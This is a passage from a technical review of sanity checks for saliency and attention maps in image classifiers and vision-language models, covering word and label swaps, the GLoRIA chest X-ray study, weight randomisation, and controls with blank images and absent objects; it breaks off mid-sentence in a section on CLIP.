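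If the model answers questions, the original question and the changed one need the same form. *Tinted Frames* (2026) found that more constrained question framings reduced the model's total attention to the image, shifted attention from the target regions to unrelated ones and spread it more widely. Changing the framing of the question altered attention about three times as much as changing only the accompanying instructions. Changing "How many dogs are there?" to "Is there a cat?" would therefore mix the effect of the framing with the effect of the animal.

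The test result also depends on which number the map explains. Suppose it is the probability of "cat" when "dog" is the only alternative. The two probabilities add up to one, so their gradients are equal and opposite. A method that uses the size of the gradient but ignores its sign will therefore produce identical maps for the two words and fail the test regardless of the model. Explaining the raw match scores avoids this.

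If the model itself writes "a dog and a cat", "cat" has more text before it than "dog" does. To keep the preceding text identical, the researcher can supply the beginning of an answer, such as "This picture shows a", and explain the score of "dog" as the next word, then the score of "cat". However, the model would have written at most one of the two words there itself.

### Label swaps on image classifiers

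With an image classifier, a researcher can swap the class label instead of a word. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, uses the term "target sensitivity" for whether the map changes after such a swap. The studies it covers measured this with several distances between maps, such as the sum of absolute differences. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) describes a version that computes the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes. This correlation should be near or below zero.

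Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) ran a larger, more recent test in *CASE*. For each combination of classifier and dataset, they took 1,000 images, kept those the classifier got right, and made two maps of each image, one for the classifier's top class and one for its second choice. They measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each map. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%. This is lenient, since two unrelated highlights of that size would overlap by 5% on average. Grad-CAM still failed on three of the four networks on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

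The choice of layer could reverse the result. On DenseNet, the one network where Grad-CAM passed, all six methods passed when the maps came from the last convolutional layer. When Williamson and colleagues took the maps from the normalisation layer just before the final pooling, four of the six failed, including Grad-CAM. A failed swap therefore shows only that a method fails at the layer tested, so it is worth trying other layers before rejecting the method.

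These failures are also hard to interpret because each image has a single label. If the picture shows one bird and the classifier's top two choices are similar species, both labels refer to the same animal, so two nearly identical maps may both be correct. *TextCAM* (2025) gives an example with a rendered object and two classifiers, one for its shape and one for its colour. Their Grad-CAM maps were almost the same, as they should be when both properties belong to one object. A word-swap test avoids this problem only if the two words refer to different things in the image.

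*CASE* also proposes a method that passed on all four networks. The method takes the gradient for the target class and removes the component it shares with the average gradient of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. This step is designed to push the maps for similar classes apart, so the pass is weaker evidence than it would be for a method without it. In a deletion test on VGG, an older network, removing the pixels that LayerCAM and ScoreCAM highlighted lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.154 and 0.147, compared with 0.132 for CASE. Both had failed the label swap on that network. They can do well on one test and fail the other because a region that supports both labels can strongly affect the output without showing what distinguishes the labels.

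Examples of successful swaps are easy to find. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) introduces a method that highlights what brings an image closer to a reference. On a photograph of a dog and a car, it highlights the car when the reference is a car and the dog when the reference is a dog. The highlight moves correctly here, but one photograph judged by eye doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

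### "That's the Wrong Lung!"

The most detailed swap test of an image-text model used chest X-rays. McInerney, Young and colleagues (2022), in *That’s the Wrong Lung!*, examined GLoRIA, a 2021 model that matches X-rays with sentences from radiology reports. A text encoder produces a vector tᵢ for each token, and a convolutional network produces a vector vⱼ for each cell of a 19 by 19 grid. The weight that token i gives to cell j is

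aᵢⱼ = exp(tᵢ · vⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(tᵢ · vₖ / τ)

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the weights concentrate. The researchers averaged these weights over all tokens in a sentence. Their maps therefore explain whole sentences, and swapping "left" for "right" directly changes only one token's contribution to the average. The text encoder can pass the change on to the other tokens, but the design still makes movement harder to detect than it would be with a map for a single word.

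The known regions came from Chest ImaGenome, which has 1,000 manually checked pairs of X-rays and reports. It links each sentence to boxes around the anatomical structures that the sentence mentions. Against these boxes, GLoRIA's maps had an AUROC of 69.07, where 50 is chance. The researchers also scored three subsets in which the location should matter more:

- sentences that report an abnormality, with an AUROC of 69.51
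- sentences whose boxes include one lung but not the other, with 65.48
- the tenth of the data in which sentences from the same report have the most distinct boxes, with 65.01.

These scores suggest fair localisation. The researchers then made five changes, each of which should lower the score if the map follows the text.

| Change | What the researchers did | Where it should matter most |
|---|---|---|
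| Left and right | Replaced "left" with "right" and the reverse | One-lung sentences |
| Shuffled report | Exchanged the boxes of sentences from the same report | Reports with distinct boxes |
| Random sentence | Used a sentence from elsewhere in the dataset | Abnormal cases |
| Random boxes | Used boxes that belong to another image | Abnormal cases |
| Swapped condition | Named a different medical condition in a sentence built from a template | Abnormal cases |

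Only random boxes clearly lowered the score. Swapping left and right in the sentence, or using a sentence about another patient, barely changed it. GLoRIA's maps thus depended on the X-ray and hardly at all on the sentence. The researchers draw no conclusion from swapping the medical condition named in the sentence, because that change also affected a control model whose maps could not depend on the text.

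A map can score well on one-lung sentences without using the text. Suppose each lung covers a quarter of the image and a map highlights both lungs equally. For a sentence about the left lung, two-thirds of the cells outside the left lung's box lie outside both lungs, and every cell inside the box scores higher than these. The other third lie in the right lung and tie with the cells inside the box. The AUROC is therefore 2/3 + ½ · 1/3, or about 0.83, and it stays the same when "left" is changed to "right".

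The maps were also very flat. McInerney and colleagues report an average entropy of 5.828 for GLoRIA, close to the 5.889 of a completely even map on 361 cells. An entropy of 5.828 is equivalent to a map spread evenly over about 340 cells. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can reach 69 even when the scores barely differ. A map that flat has almost no mass to move when the word changes.

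A radiologist rated the maps from 1 to 5. They averaged 3.1 for how much of the relevant region they covered, 1.8 for how much of the highlight was relevant, and 1.7 for how intuitive they were. This is one person's judgement on 50 cases, but it is consistent with the other evidence. The boxes are a weaker part of the study because many contain a whole lung when the sentence concerns only a small part of it. When the researchers removed these large boxes wherever a smaller one on the same side was available, GLoRIA's AUROC fell to 64.67.

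### Training the maps to follow the text

The researchers also tried to repair the maps. They had no access to the reports on which GLoRIA was originally trained, so they retrained it on MIMIC-CXR, another collection of X-rays and reports, and then varied the training in several ways:

- Word masking hid 30% of the words at random, so that the model could not rely on a few telling ones.
- Clinical masking hid half of the medical terms.
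- A "No Attn" token added one extra vector to the grid, which a sentence could match when no part of the image fitted it.
- One version used only sentences that report an abnormality.
- Another received 30 labelled examples, on which the researchers trained the attention to fall inside the boxes. They used 30 more to decide when to stop.
- A control version trained on random sentences, which gave it nothing to learn about the link between text and image.

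The table shows three results for each model. The divergence measures how much the map changes when a random sentence replaces the real one, and zero means no change. The last column shows how often the model's overall match score was higher for the right sentence than for a random one, where chance is 50%.

| Model | AUROC | Divergence | Right sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published GLoRIA | 69.1 | 0.08 | 70.3% |
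| Retrained | 55.8 | 0.04 | 82.9% |
| Word masking | 61.4 | 0.05 | 81.6% |
| Clinical masking | 54.7 | 0.03 | 81.5% |
| "No Attn" token | 57.0 | 0.04 | 81.9% |
| Abnormal sentences only | 55.9 | 0.11 | 76.6% |
| 30 labelled examples | 63.9 | 0.17 | 79.6% |
| Random sentences | 38.9 | 0.00 | 51.3% |

Word masking had the best AUROC of the retrained models without labelled regions, but its maps were still fairly insensitive to changes in the text. When the researchers swapped left and right, the model with 30 labelled examples lost the most, followed by the "No Attn" model and the one trained on abnormal sentences. The same three reacted most to shuffled reports and random sentences. Choosing among the retrained models without labelled regions by AUROC would therefore have meant picking word masking over the two whose maps followed the text better.

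Training on the 30 labelled examples is the best-supported fix. Training on boxes was expected to raise AUROC, and the model could have improved by learning where lungs usually are. Its larger drop under the left-right swap suggests that it also learned a connection with the words. However, the change is still modest. The best model here reached 0.17. On the same kind of measure, method A's two maps in the worked example are about 0.01 apart, and method B's are between 0.5 and 1 apart, depending on whether one averages or adds the two directions of the divergence.

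The evidence for the "No Attn" token is mixed. The radiologist rated its maps as the most intuitive and the most precise, and the method needs no labelled regions. But its maps changed no more under random text than those of the plain retrained model (0.04 for both). The token may help mainly by showing no highlight when a sentence has no particular location, which the radiologist noticed was often the case. The weight on the token was lower for images with an abnormality (a correlation of −0.47), so it could help decide when to hide the map.

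The last column rules out the explanation that the maps stayed still because the model ignored the text. The retrained model preferred the correct sentence to a random one 83% of the time, so its match score did depend on the text. But that score compares one vector for the whole image with one for the whole sentence and doesn't use the map, so a good score is weak evidence about the map. A good score also doesn't show that the model used "left" and "right", because a random sentence usually differs in much more than the side.

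### Changing the question in recent models

GLoRIA predates current models, in which a language model receives the visual tokens directly. In these models, attention responds somewhat to the question. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) measured attention from the last token of a question to the box around the object the question was about, and divided it by the average for random boxes of the same size elsewhere in the image. Across 14 models, the ratio for single questions ranged from 1.75 to 4.01, where 1 is chance. When other questions about the same scene came first, the ratio rose by 1% to 55%, even though most of those questions concerned other parts of it.

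These ratios don't show whether the map changes when the word does. Random boxes contain more background than boxes around objects, so a map that highlighted every object in the scene would also get a ratio above 1. A stricter test would divide the attention on the dog when the question is about the dog by the attention on the dog when the question is about the cat.

Attention sinks hold part of the attention in place regardless of the question, and *See What You Are Told* (2025) found them among the visual tokens of LLaVA 1.5. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) corrects for this by dividing the map for a question by the map for a generic instruction on the same image. The correction can reverse the outcome of a swap test. Suppose method A from the worked example puts 0.425 on the dog and 0.275 on the cat for a generic instruction. After division, the dog scores higher for "dog" (1.06 to 0.91)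 and the cat scores higher for "cat" (1.09 to 0.94). Method A now passes on both words, but changing the word still moves only 0.05 of the mass. The corrected map helps locate the part that depends on the question but doesn't show how small that part is, so it is best reported with the movement of the uncorrected map.

Layers also differ in how much their attention changes with the prompt. *CAI* (2025) compared three prompts on each of 1,000 COCO images and found that asking LLaVA 1.5 for a caption increased its attention to the image in 30 of 32 layers. The paper suggests that the first two layers are relatively insensitive to the prompt. These layers also give the image far more attention than the rest, so adding up raw attention over all layers would give the most weight to the layers that respond least. The resulting map would seem to change less with the prompt than attention in the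 later layers does.

### Harder swaps

Swapping "dog" for "cat" is an easy test because most image-text models can tell the two apart. A harder test uses an image of two dogs and changes a word for colour, size or position, so that the map should move from one dog to the other. A map that highlights every dog fails this test, though it would pass a swap between "dog" and "cat".

Saliency maps seem to match colour words best. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a gradient method for CLIP and uses it to compare kinds of words. On a photograph of three toys, the map for "toy" highlights all three, and adding a colour moves the highlight to the toy of that colour. The paper also compares maps on 50 CLEVR scenes with outlines of the objects that each word describes. The mean cosine similarity was 0.67 for colour, 0.60 for shape, 0.58 for material, 0.46 for size and 0.28 for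 location. The correlations reported for the same maps are below 0.05 in every category, so there is better evidence for the order of the categories than for the quality of any of the maps. The categories also differ in how many objects a word covers, which affects the cosine similarity.

Adding a location word had no visible effect. The map for "left sphere" matched the correct sphere no better than the map for "sphere". This resembles the result for "left" and "right" in GLoRIA, although the model and method were different.

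An adjective swap needs three versions of the text. *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models* (2023) compares phrases with the correct adjective, a wrong adjective and no adjective. If "red car", "blue car" and "car" all produce the same map, the adjective didn't affect it. If the maps for "red car" and "blue car" differ from the map for "car" in the same way, the map responds to the presence of an adjective, not its meaning.

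Existing datasets are a weak test of whether a map reflects relations between objects. *Words aren't enough, their order matters* (2020) shuffled the words of the phrases in RefCOCOg and asked people to find the object. They succeeded on 83.7% of the test images, while random choice would succeed on fewer than half. So for most of these phrases, the words identify the object regardless of their order, and a map can be right without being sensitive to the relation. A relation swap needs pairs such as "the dog behind the cat" and "the cat behind the dog", which differ only in word order.

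For left and right, a researcher can also keep the word the same and mirror the image. *AnatomiX, an Anatomy-Aware Grounded Multimodal Large Language Model for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) flips X-rays horizontally and asks for structures on the patient's left. A model that has only learned where the left lung usually appears will still point there. The researcher has to decide in advance which answer is correct, because a flipped X-ray looks like that of a person whose organs are reversed. "Left lung" could mean the lung that was on the left before the flip or the one that now appears in its place.

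### When a map is right to stay where it is

If a model ignores the changed word, as CLIP probably does with "left", a faithful map should not move. In *VL-CheckList*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether seven models gave a correct caption a higher match score than a caption with one part replaced. CLIP preferred the correct caption 83% of the time when the object was wrong and 68% when an attribute was wrong. When the spatial relation was wrong, as in "cat under table" for a cat on a table, the figure was 49.1%, no better than guessing. A map that stays the same after a spatial word is swapped may therefore describe CLIP accurately.

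*Grad-ECLIP* reports a similar case with a colour, using a photograph of horses, none of them white. The map for "white horse" stayed on the horses, and the map for "white" alone highlighted nothing. Across the paper's wider sample of such mismatched phrases, the match score stayed close to the score for the noun alone. The map and the score agree, which supports the view that CLIP made little use of the adjective. The map is therefore not a failure, although someone who expected it to show that the phrase was wrong might count it as one.

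Two words can also depend on the same part of the image. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) kept the words fixed and replaced objects in photographs, for instance a laptop in an office with something that doesn't belong there. They asked several models to name the object in that place. When moderate noise covered an object that belonged in the scene, the models still named it correctly about half the time. When the same noise covered a replacement that didn't belong, accuracy fell almost to zero. The models must have relied partly on the surroundings. If a model infers both "keyboard" and "mouse" from the desk, the correct maps for the two words overlap on the desk.

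In the extreme case, the model answers without using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) identifies chest X-ray systems that do this. For such a system, a map that moved from one lung to the other when the word changed would be misleading, and one that stayed still would be closer to the truth.

A researcher should therefore record how the model's output changes along with the map. For a matching model, this means comparing the scores of the correct and altered text over many images. If the scores don't differ systematically, the swap cannot test the map. For a model that answers questions, the researcher can ask a question whose answer depends on the swapped word. If an image shows a red cube on the left and a blue cube on the right, the model should answer "red" to "What colour is the cube on the left?" and "blue" when "left" is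 changed to "right". A model that consistently gets such pairs right must be using the word.

The effect of changing the word can also be measured inside the model. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that refer to either of two objects, such as the front or the back one. It measures whether the visual tokens over an object represent its shape and colour more strongly when the prompt refers to that object, and uses shapes and colours absent from the object as a control. In a model with a causal mask, the prompt can affect the visual tokens only if it comes before the image.

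Even when the answers change correctly, an accurate map may move less between "left" and "right" than between "dog" and "cat". To work out which cube is on the left, a model may have to compare the positions of both, in which case an accurate map would give each cube some of the mass for either word. The model can get the colour only from the cube being asked about, so the map should still shift somewhat towards that cube, but not by close to the maximum.

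## Controls with blank images, absent objects and random weights

A word swap leaves the image and the model unchanged. Four other controls remove something the model needs to connect the word with its referent. If the map still highlights the same place, something other than that connection produced the highlight.

| Control | What the researcher changes | What a valid map should do | What a failure points to |
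|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Replaces the photograph with a single colour | Come out flat or close to zero | A fixed pattern from patch positions, image borders or attention sinks |
| Another example's image | Makes the map from a different photograph but scores it against the original region | Score at chance level | A bias towards places where objects usually are |
| Random weights | Replaces what the model has learned with random numbers | Lose its resemblance to the original map | A map that depends on the picture or the architecture alone |
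| Absent object | Names something that the image does not contain | Show much weaker support than for an object that is there | Scaling that brings every map to full strength |

### Blank and exchanged images

In a blank image, all patches look the same, so no region contains evidence for "cat". A model that writes text may still produce the word because the prompt suggests it, but a valid map shouldn't highlight any region. An attention map can still have peaks, because attention sinks remain and the model adds position information to the patches. If this pattern correlates strongly with the map of a real photograph, much of the real map doesn't depend on what the photograph shows.

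The colour of the blank image matters because some methods pass automatically on certain colours. With Gradient × Input, an image whose pixel values are all zero gives an empty map for any model. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the image and a baseline, so the map is also empty if the blank image is the baseline. RISE fills masked areas with a fixed colour, and masking a blank image of that colour changes nothing, so the map is flat. The blank image should therefore differ from the method's baseline. Testing several colours also helps, because a uniform image is unlike the training data and a model may respond oddly to a particular colour.

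In the exchanged-image control, the researcher makes a map for "cat" from a second photograph and scores it against the cat's position in the first. The score should fall to chance. Any agreement above chance estimates how much of the original score comes from typical object positions.

A map can pass this control and still fail a word swap. GLoRIA's maps passed a version that used boxes from other X-rays, but failed when the sentence changed.

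### Random weights and random labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the random-weights control for image classifiers. A network's weights contain what it has learned, so a map that stays the same when random values replace them cannot help find faults in the trained network.

In the main version, cascading randomisation, the researchers started with a trained network and gave its output layer new random weights. They then worked down towards the input, making a new map at each step, until the whole network was random. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest as trained. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing).

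In a separate test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks could do this only by memorising the labels, and their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of normally trained networks. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If training on these scans leaves the explanations unchanged, the explanations cannot be about the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

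The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was random. With random labels, Guided Backprop's maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input had mixed results. On a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised many blocks, but the signs of the scores changed almost at once. The rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero when the researchers compared signed scores, but not when they compared absolute values. Someone who looked only at brightness would therefore conclude that these methods failed.

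### Why outlines survive

One reason a saliency map can resemble the input is that the gradient is multiplied by the input. The background pixels of an MNIST image are zero, so the product is zero everywhere outside the digit. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the result still looked like the digit.

Convolution can also produce outlines. Take a network with a single 3 by 3 filter w, which sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest over the image to give an output l. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

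∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, with k and m from −1 to 1

where a is 1 at positions where the filter's response is at least zero, and 0 elsewhere. In an even region, neighbouring positions have the same value of a, so the gradient is constant. It changes near an edge, where the pattern of ones and zeros changes. Such a network traces edges even if its filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that deeper networks behave similarly.

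They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model or training data. The maps from Guided Backprop and its variants resembled that output most. An edge detector often outlines the object that the classifier names, so its output is easy to mistake for an explanation.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of the multiplication by running Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without it. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original map was about half as high as with it.

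The image results did not hold for text. On a text classifier, the maps from both versions of Integrated Gradients became dissimilar to the originals as soon as the researchers randomised the first layer. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to the method summing scores over all the numbers in a word's vector, which lets positive and negative scores cancel. Visual tokens are also long vectors, so a map computed on them may behave more like the text case than a map computed on pixels. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication, which would show which case a particular model resembles.

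### Criticism of the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can decide the result of a random-weights test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, and even a random network may respond to its shape. Correct maps of the random and trained networks would then both highlight the digit, so their similarity would not show that the saliency method is at fault. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same problem.

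Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns and also which images the researcher uses for the test. To isolate the effect of training on the map for an image x, they average over the tasks t from which the image could come:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S is the map, Mₜ the network trained on task t, and M′ the random network. The original test considers only one natural task per image. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks for which the correct map of a trained network should look different from that of a random one:

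- They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to identify the addition and another the digit.
- They joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes.

Guided Backprop now passed. In the joined photographs, its map for the trained network had positive scores only on the espresso, while its map for the random network had them on both photographs. The plain gradient also passed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the corrected test gives no reason to prefer either method and may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all. However, they judged the maps by eye on selected examples and reported no similarity scores.

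Their results are compatible with the 2018 results. In Guided Backprop, training may determine which object the map highlights, while the image determines the fine lines within it. This would also fit the CLEVR-XAI results, where Guided Backprop mostly picked out the right object. For vision-language models, using images with two nameable objects avoids much of the confounding, because nothing in a random network would make its map favor the object that the word names.

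Binder, Weber and colleagues object to the order of randomisation in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023). Starting at the output leaves the lower layers intact until late in the cascade. Channels that respond strongly to the dog still send large values upwards, which will probably still strongly affect the output of the random layers above, so a map that highlights the dog at this stage may be accurate. The researchers also point out that uninformative noise does well in the test because it never resembles the original map, and they conclude that the test should not be used to rank methods.

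A recent variant compares the calculations behind the maps. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes several attribution methods as ways of distributing weight over paths from the output back to the input. It measures how much two such distributions, Π_A and Π_B, differ by the Hellinger distance

H = √(1 − Σ √(Π_A(ζ) · Π_B(ζ)))

where the sum runs over all paths ζ. The distance is zero if the distributions are identical and one if they have no path in common. It rose as soon as the first layer was random and levelled off near the value for a fully random model.

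The maps changed less than the paths. On a vision transformer, maps from a version of LRP kept a rank correlation of 0.454 in absolute value with the original maps after full randomisation. How similar an image's maps remained was almost unrelated to how far its paths had changed. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that the maps still fail the randomisation test, which is what matters to someone who sees only the map. The path distance helps locate the problem because it shows that the calculation depends on the weights, but much of this dependence does not appear in the map.

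### The choice of similarity measure

*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) presents a small classifier for medical images that produces its own saliency map on a grid of 196 patches. Angelakis compared maps before and after fully randomising the model's weights, using 28 images, four from each of seven datasets. The first row below is the classifier's own map. Attention Rollout combines attention weights across layers, and its gradient version also uses gradients. The top 10% of patches in two unrelated maps would have an overlap of about 0.10 on average.

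| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH-ViT's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM on tokens | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Randomising qZACH-ViT's weights hardly changes its map when measured by cosine similarity, but leaves nothing of the original pattern when measured by rank correlation and overlap. The measures disagree because cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, if a map gives four patches the scores 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, and randomisation reverses their order, the rank correlation is −1 but the cosine similarity is still 0.98.

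More generally, for two uncorrelated maps the cosine is

cos = 1 / √((1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²))

where c₁ and c₂ are each map's standard deviation divided by its mean. If both are 0.2, the cosine is 0.96, about what Angelakis found. A cosine of 0.963 can therefore come from maps with no relationship at all.

The choice of measure also nearly reverses the order of the methods. Integrated Gradients and Attention Rollout changed most by cosine similarity but kept the largest overlap. Angelakis calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method on all four of his measures (the fourth is a divergence), but its overlap of 0.225 doesn't support that. With only 28 images, small differences in the table may be due to chance.

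A low similarity also has to be checked against noise. RISE has the lowest overlap, but on the trained network its maps agreed with those from covering one patch at a time no better than random scores did (a correlation of 0.011, compared with 0.001). Randomizing the weights can remove very little signal from such maps. As in the word-swap test, a repeat run on the trained model would show how much similarity to expect when nothing has changed. Comparing maps from two different random networks provides a reference for the lower end of similarity.

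### Randomising a vision-language model part by part

Weight randomisation has been rare in research on models that combine images and text. Kibria and colleagues found no randomisation measure in the 52 studies they reviewed, all from before February 2024. They explain that researchers would have to decide what to randomise and how much, and measure the resulting damage in a way that works across different kinds of input.

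*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) is a partial exception. Its method can explain CLIP, but the randomisation test used VGG16, an image classifier, and a single pair of photographs, of a bee and a fly. Shuffling the weights layer by layer from the output down reduced the rank correlation with the original map to 0.09 after one layer, and it stayed between −0.27 and 0.28 after that. Shuffling only one layer at a time left a correlation between 0.3 and 0.7 for 11 of the 16 layers, and 0.92 for one. The paper concludes that the maps depend strongly on the learned weights, but the single-layer results support this less well.

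McInerney and colleagues trained a version of GLoRIA on random sentences, which is a closer equivalent of the random-labels test. Its maps stopped changing with the text, as valid maps should after such training. But the normally retrained model's maps changed very little with the text either, so the difference between the two models was small.

A vision-language model that generates text has three parts that researchers can randomise separately: the vision encoder, the connector (a small adapter network) and the language model.

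| Randomised part | What remains | What an unchanged map would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | A trained language model, but visual tokens without learned information about objects | The map follows contrast, colour or position in the picture |
| Connector | An encoder that still separates the objects, but whose output the language model can't interpret | The map shows what stands out to the vision encoder |
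| Language model | Intact visual tokens, but no learned connection between them and words | The map doesn't depend on how the model processes the word |

A practical test could run as follows:

1. Make maps for "dog" and "cat" on images with both animals, and compute the movement between them as in the word-swap test.
2. Randomise one part and leave the other two as trained.
3. Make the maps again for the same two words. A randomised model will rarely write "cat" itself, so the researcher has to supply the text and explain the score of "cat" as the next word.
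4. Compare the maps by rank correlation and top-10% overlap, and compute the movement again.
5. Repeat with several sets of random weights, then restore the part and randomise the next one.

Similarity alone would be hard to interpret, because an accurate map of a model with a random vision encoder might still show outlines. Many models have skip connections, which carry a patch's content past each layer, so the patches over the cat can still differ from the background. Movement avoids this problem because an outline that appears in the maps for both words cancels out. Linking a word to its referent requires all three trained parts, so the average movement should be close to zero whichever part is random. If it stays clearly positive, the correct location comes from outside the model, for instance from a separate segmentation model that the attribution method uses to refine its maps.

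Randomising the language model can't change a map made only from attention weights inside the vision encoder, so that test is unnecessary. CLIP has two encoders to randomise instead of the three parts. A random text encoder still produces different vectors for "dog" and "cat", so the maps may differ between the words, but they should no longer favour the correct animal.

The random weights should have a similar range to the trained ones, or the model may produce extreme values that make the maps meaningless. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer keeps their range. A milder option is to restore the language model's weights from before it was trained on images, if they are available. This tests how much of the map depends on what the language model learned from images.

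### Words for absent objects

Asking for a map of "giraffe" on a photograph of a kitchen tests whether a map can indicate that nothing in the image supports the word. The test is valid only if the model correctly answers that there is no giraffe. If it answers that there is one, the map should highlight the region that misled it, as in the example of the sheep mistaken for a cow.

Many maps highlight something regardless because of how they are scaled. qZACH-ViT computes a number eᵢ for each patch that says how strongly the patch supports a class, and the average over patches gives a class score. (The model does this at two depths and combines the results.) The map is then a softmax of these numbers:

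Aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The softmax makes the scores in the map always add up to one. Suppose four patches in one image have the values 5, 3, 3 and 3, which average 3.5 and support the class. Four patches in another image have the values −5, −7, −7 and −7, which average −6.5 and count against it. Both maps put 0.71 on the first patch and about 0.10 on each of the others. The softmax keeps only the differences between patches, so the map can't show whether the class has any support. Attention weights have the same property. GLoRIA adds a "No Attn" token so that some of the weight can fall outside the image.

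Min-max scaling has a similar effect. It subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so the highest score in every map becomes one. A map whose scores range from 0.2100 to 0.2104 then gets the same range of colours as a map whose scores range from 0.10 to 0.60.

Rescaling a map can also hide useful information. With Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. If "giraffe" matches the kitchen no better than it matches the baseline, the scores should add up to zero or less. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled their maps to between −1 and 1, and they acknowledge that the rescaled maps don't show this property.

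Ranking can also hide the size of an effect. Distance Explainer masks an image many times, ranks the masked versions by their distance from a reference, and uses only the top and bottom 10%. A consistent but tiny difference can therefore produce a clear map. For a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle", the map highlighted the wheels when the masks left 10% or less of the image visible, and the body of the car when they left 20% to 90% visible. Highlighting the wheels is reasonable, since bicycles have wheels too. A word for an absent object is a stricter control if the object shares no parts or typical surroundings with anything in the image.

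Researchers running this control should compare unscaled scores for present and absent objects, or draw both maps with the same colour scale. One possible measure is how often the peak for a present object is higher than the peak for an absent one on the same image, where chance is 50%. For softmax maps, they should use the scores from before the softmax. They should also show the model's overall score for each word next to its map.

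Signed scores can also mark a word as contradicting the image. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CLIP4DM, which scores the words of a caption but doesn't produce an image map. For the caption "A man riding snowboard down a snow covered slope", it identifies "snowboard" as the word that doesn't fit the photograph.

CLIP4DM, by Nam and colleagues, adapts the method of Chefer and colleagues. It keeps the negative products of attention weight and gradient, because these come from connections that lower the match score. Multiplying two negative values would give a misleading positive one, so CLIP4DM averages the results over the last three layers instead of multiplying layer by layer, as the original method does. A word's score is the average over its tokens, and the method flags the word if its score falls below a small negative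 threshold.

FOIL is a set of COCO captions in which one noun has been replaced by a similar one, such as "bicycle" for "car". CLIP4DM gave the wrong word the lowest score in 83.6% of cases with a large CLIP model and in 73.2% with a smaller one. ALOHa, an earlier method that combines several models and uses reference captions, reached 40.0%. The task is fairly easy because every caption has exactly one wrong word and CLIP4DM always picks one word. On 400 captions written by models and checked by people, CLIP4DM with the large model found a wrong object in only 34.8% of cases, compared with 20.3% for ALOHa.

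These scores could serve as a check before anyone interprets a map. If "snowboard" has a negative score, a bright region in its map is probably a product of scaling. How well this works depends on the threshold. Nam and colleagues tested two thresholds on 955 generated images and their prompts. The stricter one found only 23.1% of the wrong words, and 48.7% of the words it flagged were wrong. The more lenient one found 51.6% of the wrong words, but 36.5% of the words it flagged were wrong.

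## Results for image-text matching and document retrieval models

CLIP outputs a single match score for an image and a text, so a map for "cat" has to divide that score among the patches. A similarity map instead compares each patch's final vector with the text vector. The score doesn't depend on these final patch vectors, as *Grad-ECLIP* points out, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. A patch affects the score only earlier, when attention passes its information to the class token.

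### Dividing one score among patches

Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models*, draw their maps from this earlier stage. Each layer adds its output to the class token's vector, so the final image vector I is roughly the sum of what the layers added. Most of what matters for the score comes from attention in the last few layers, where each output is itself a sum over tokens. If ψₜ is everything that token t passed to the class token in those layers, and T is the text vector, then

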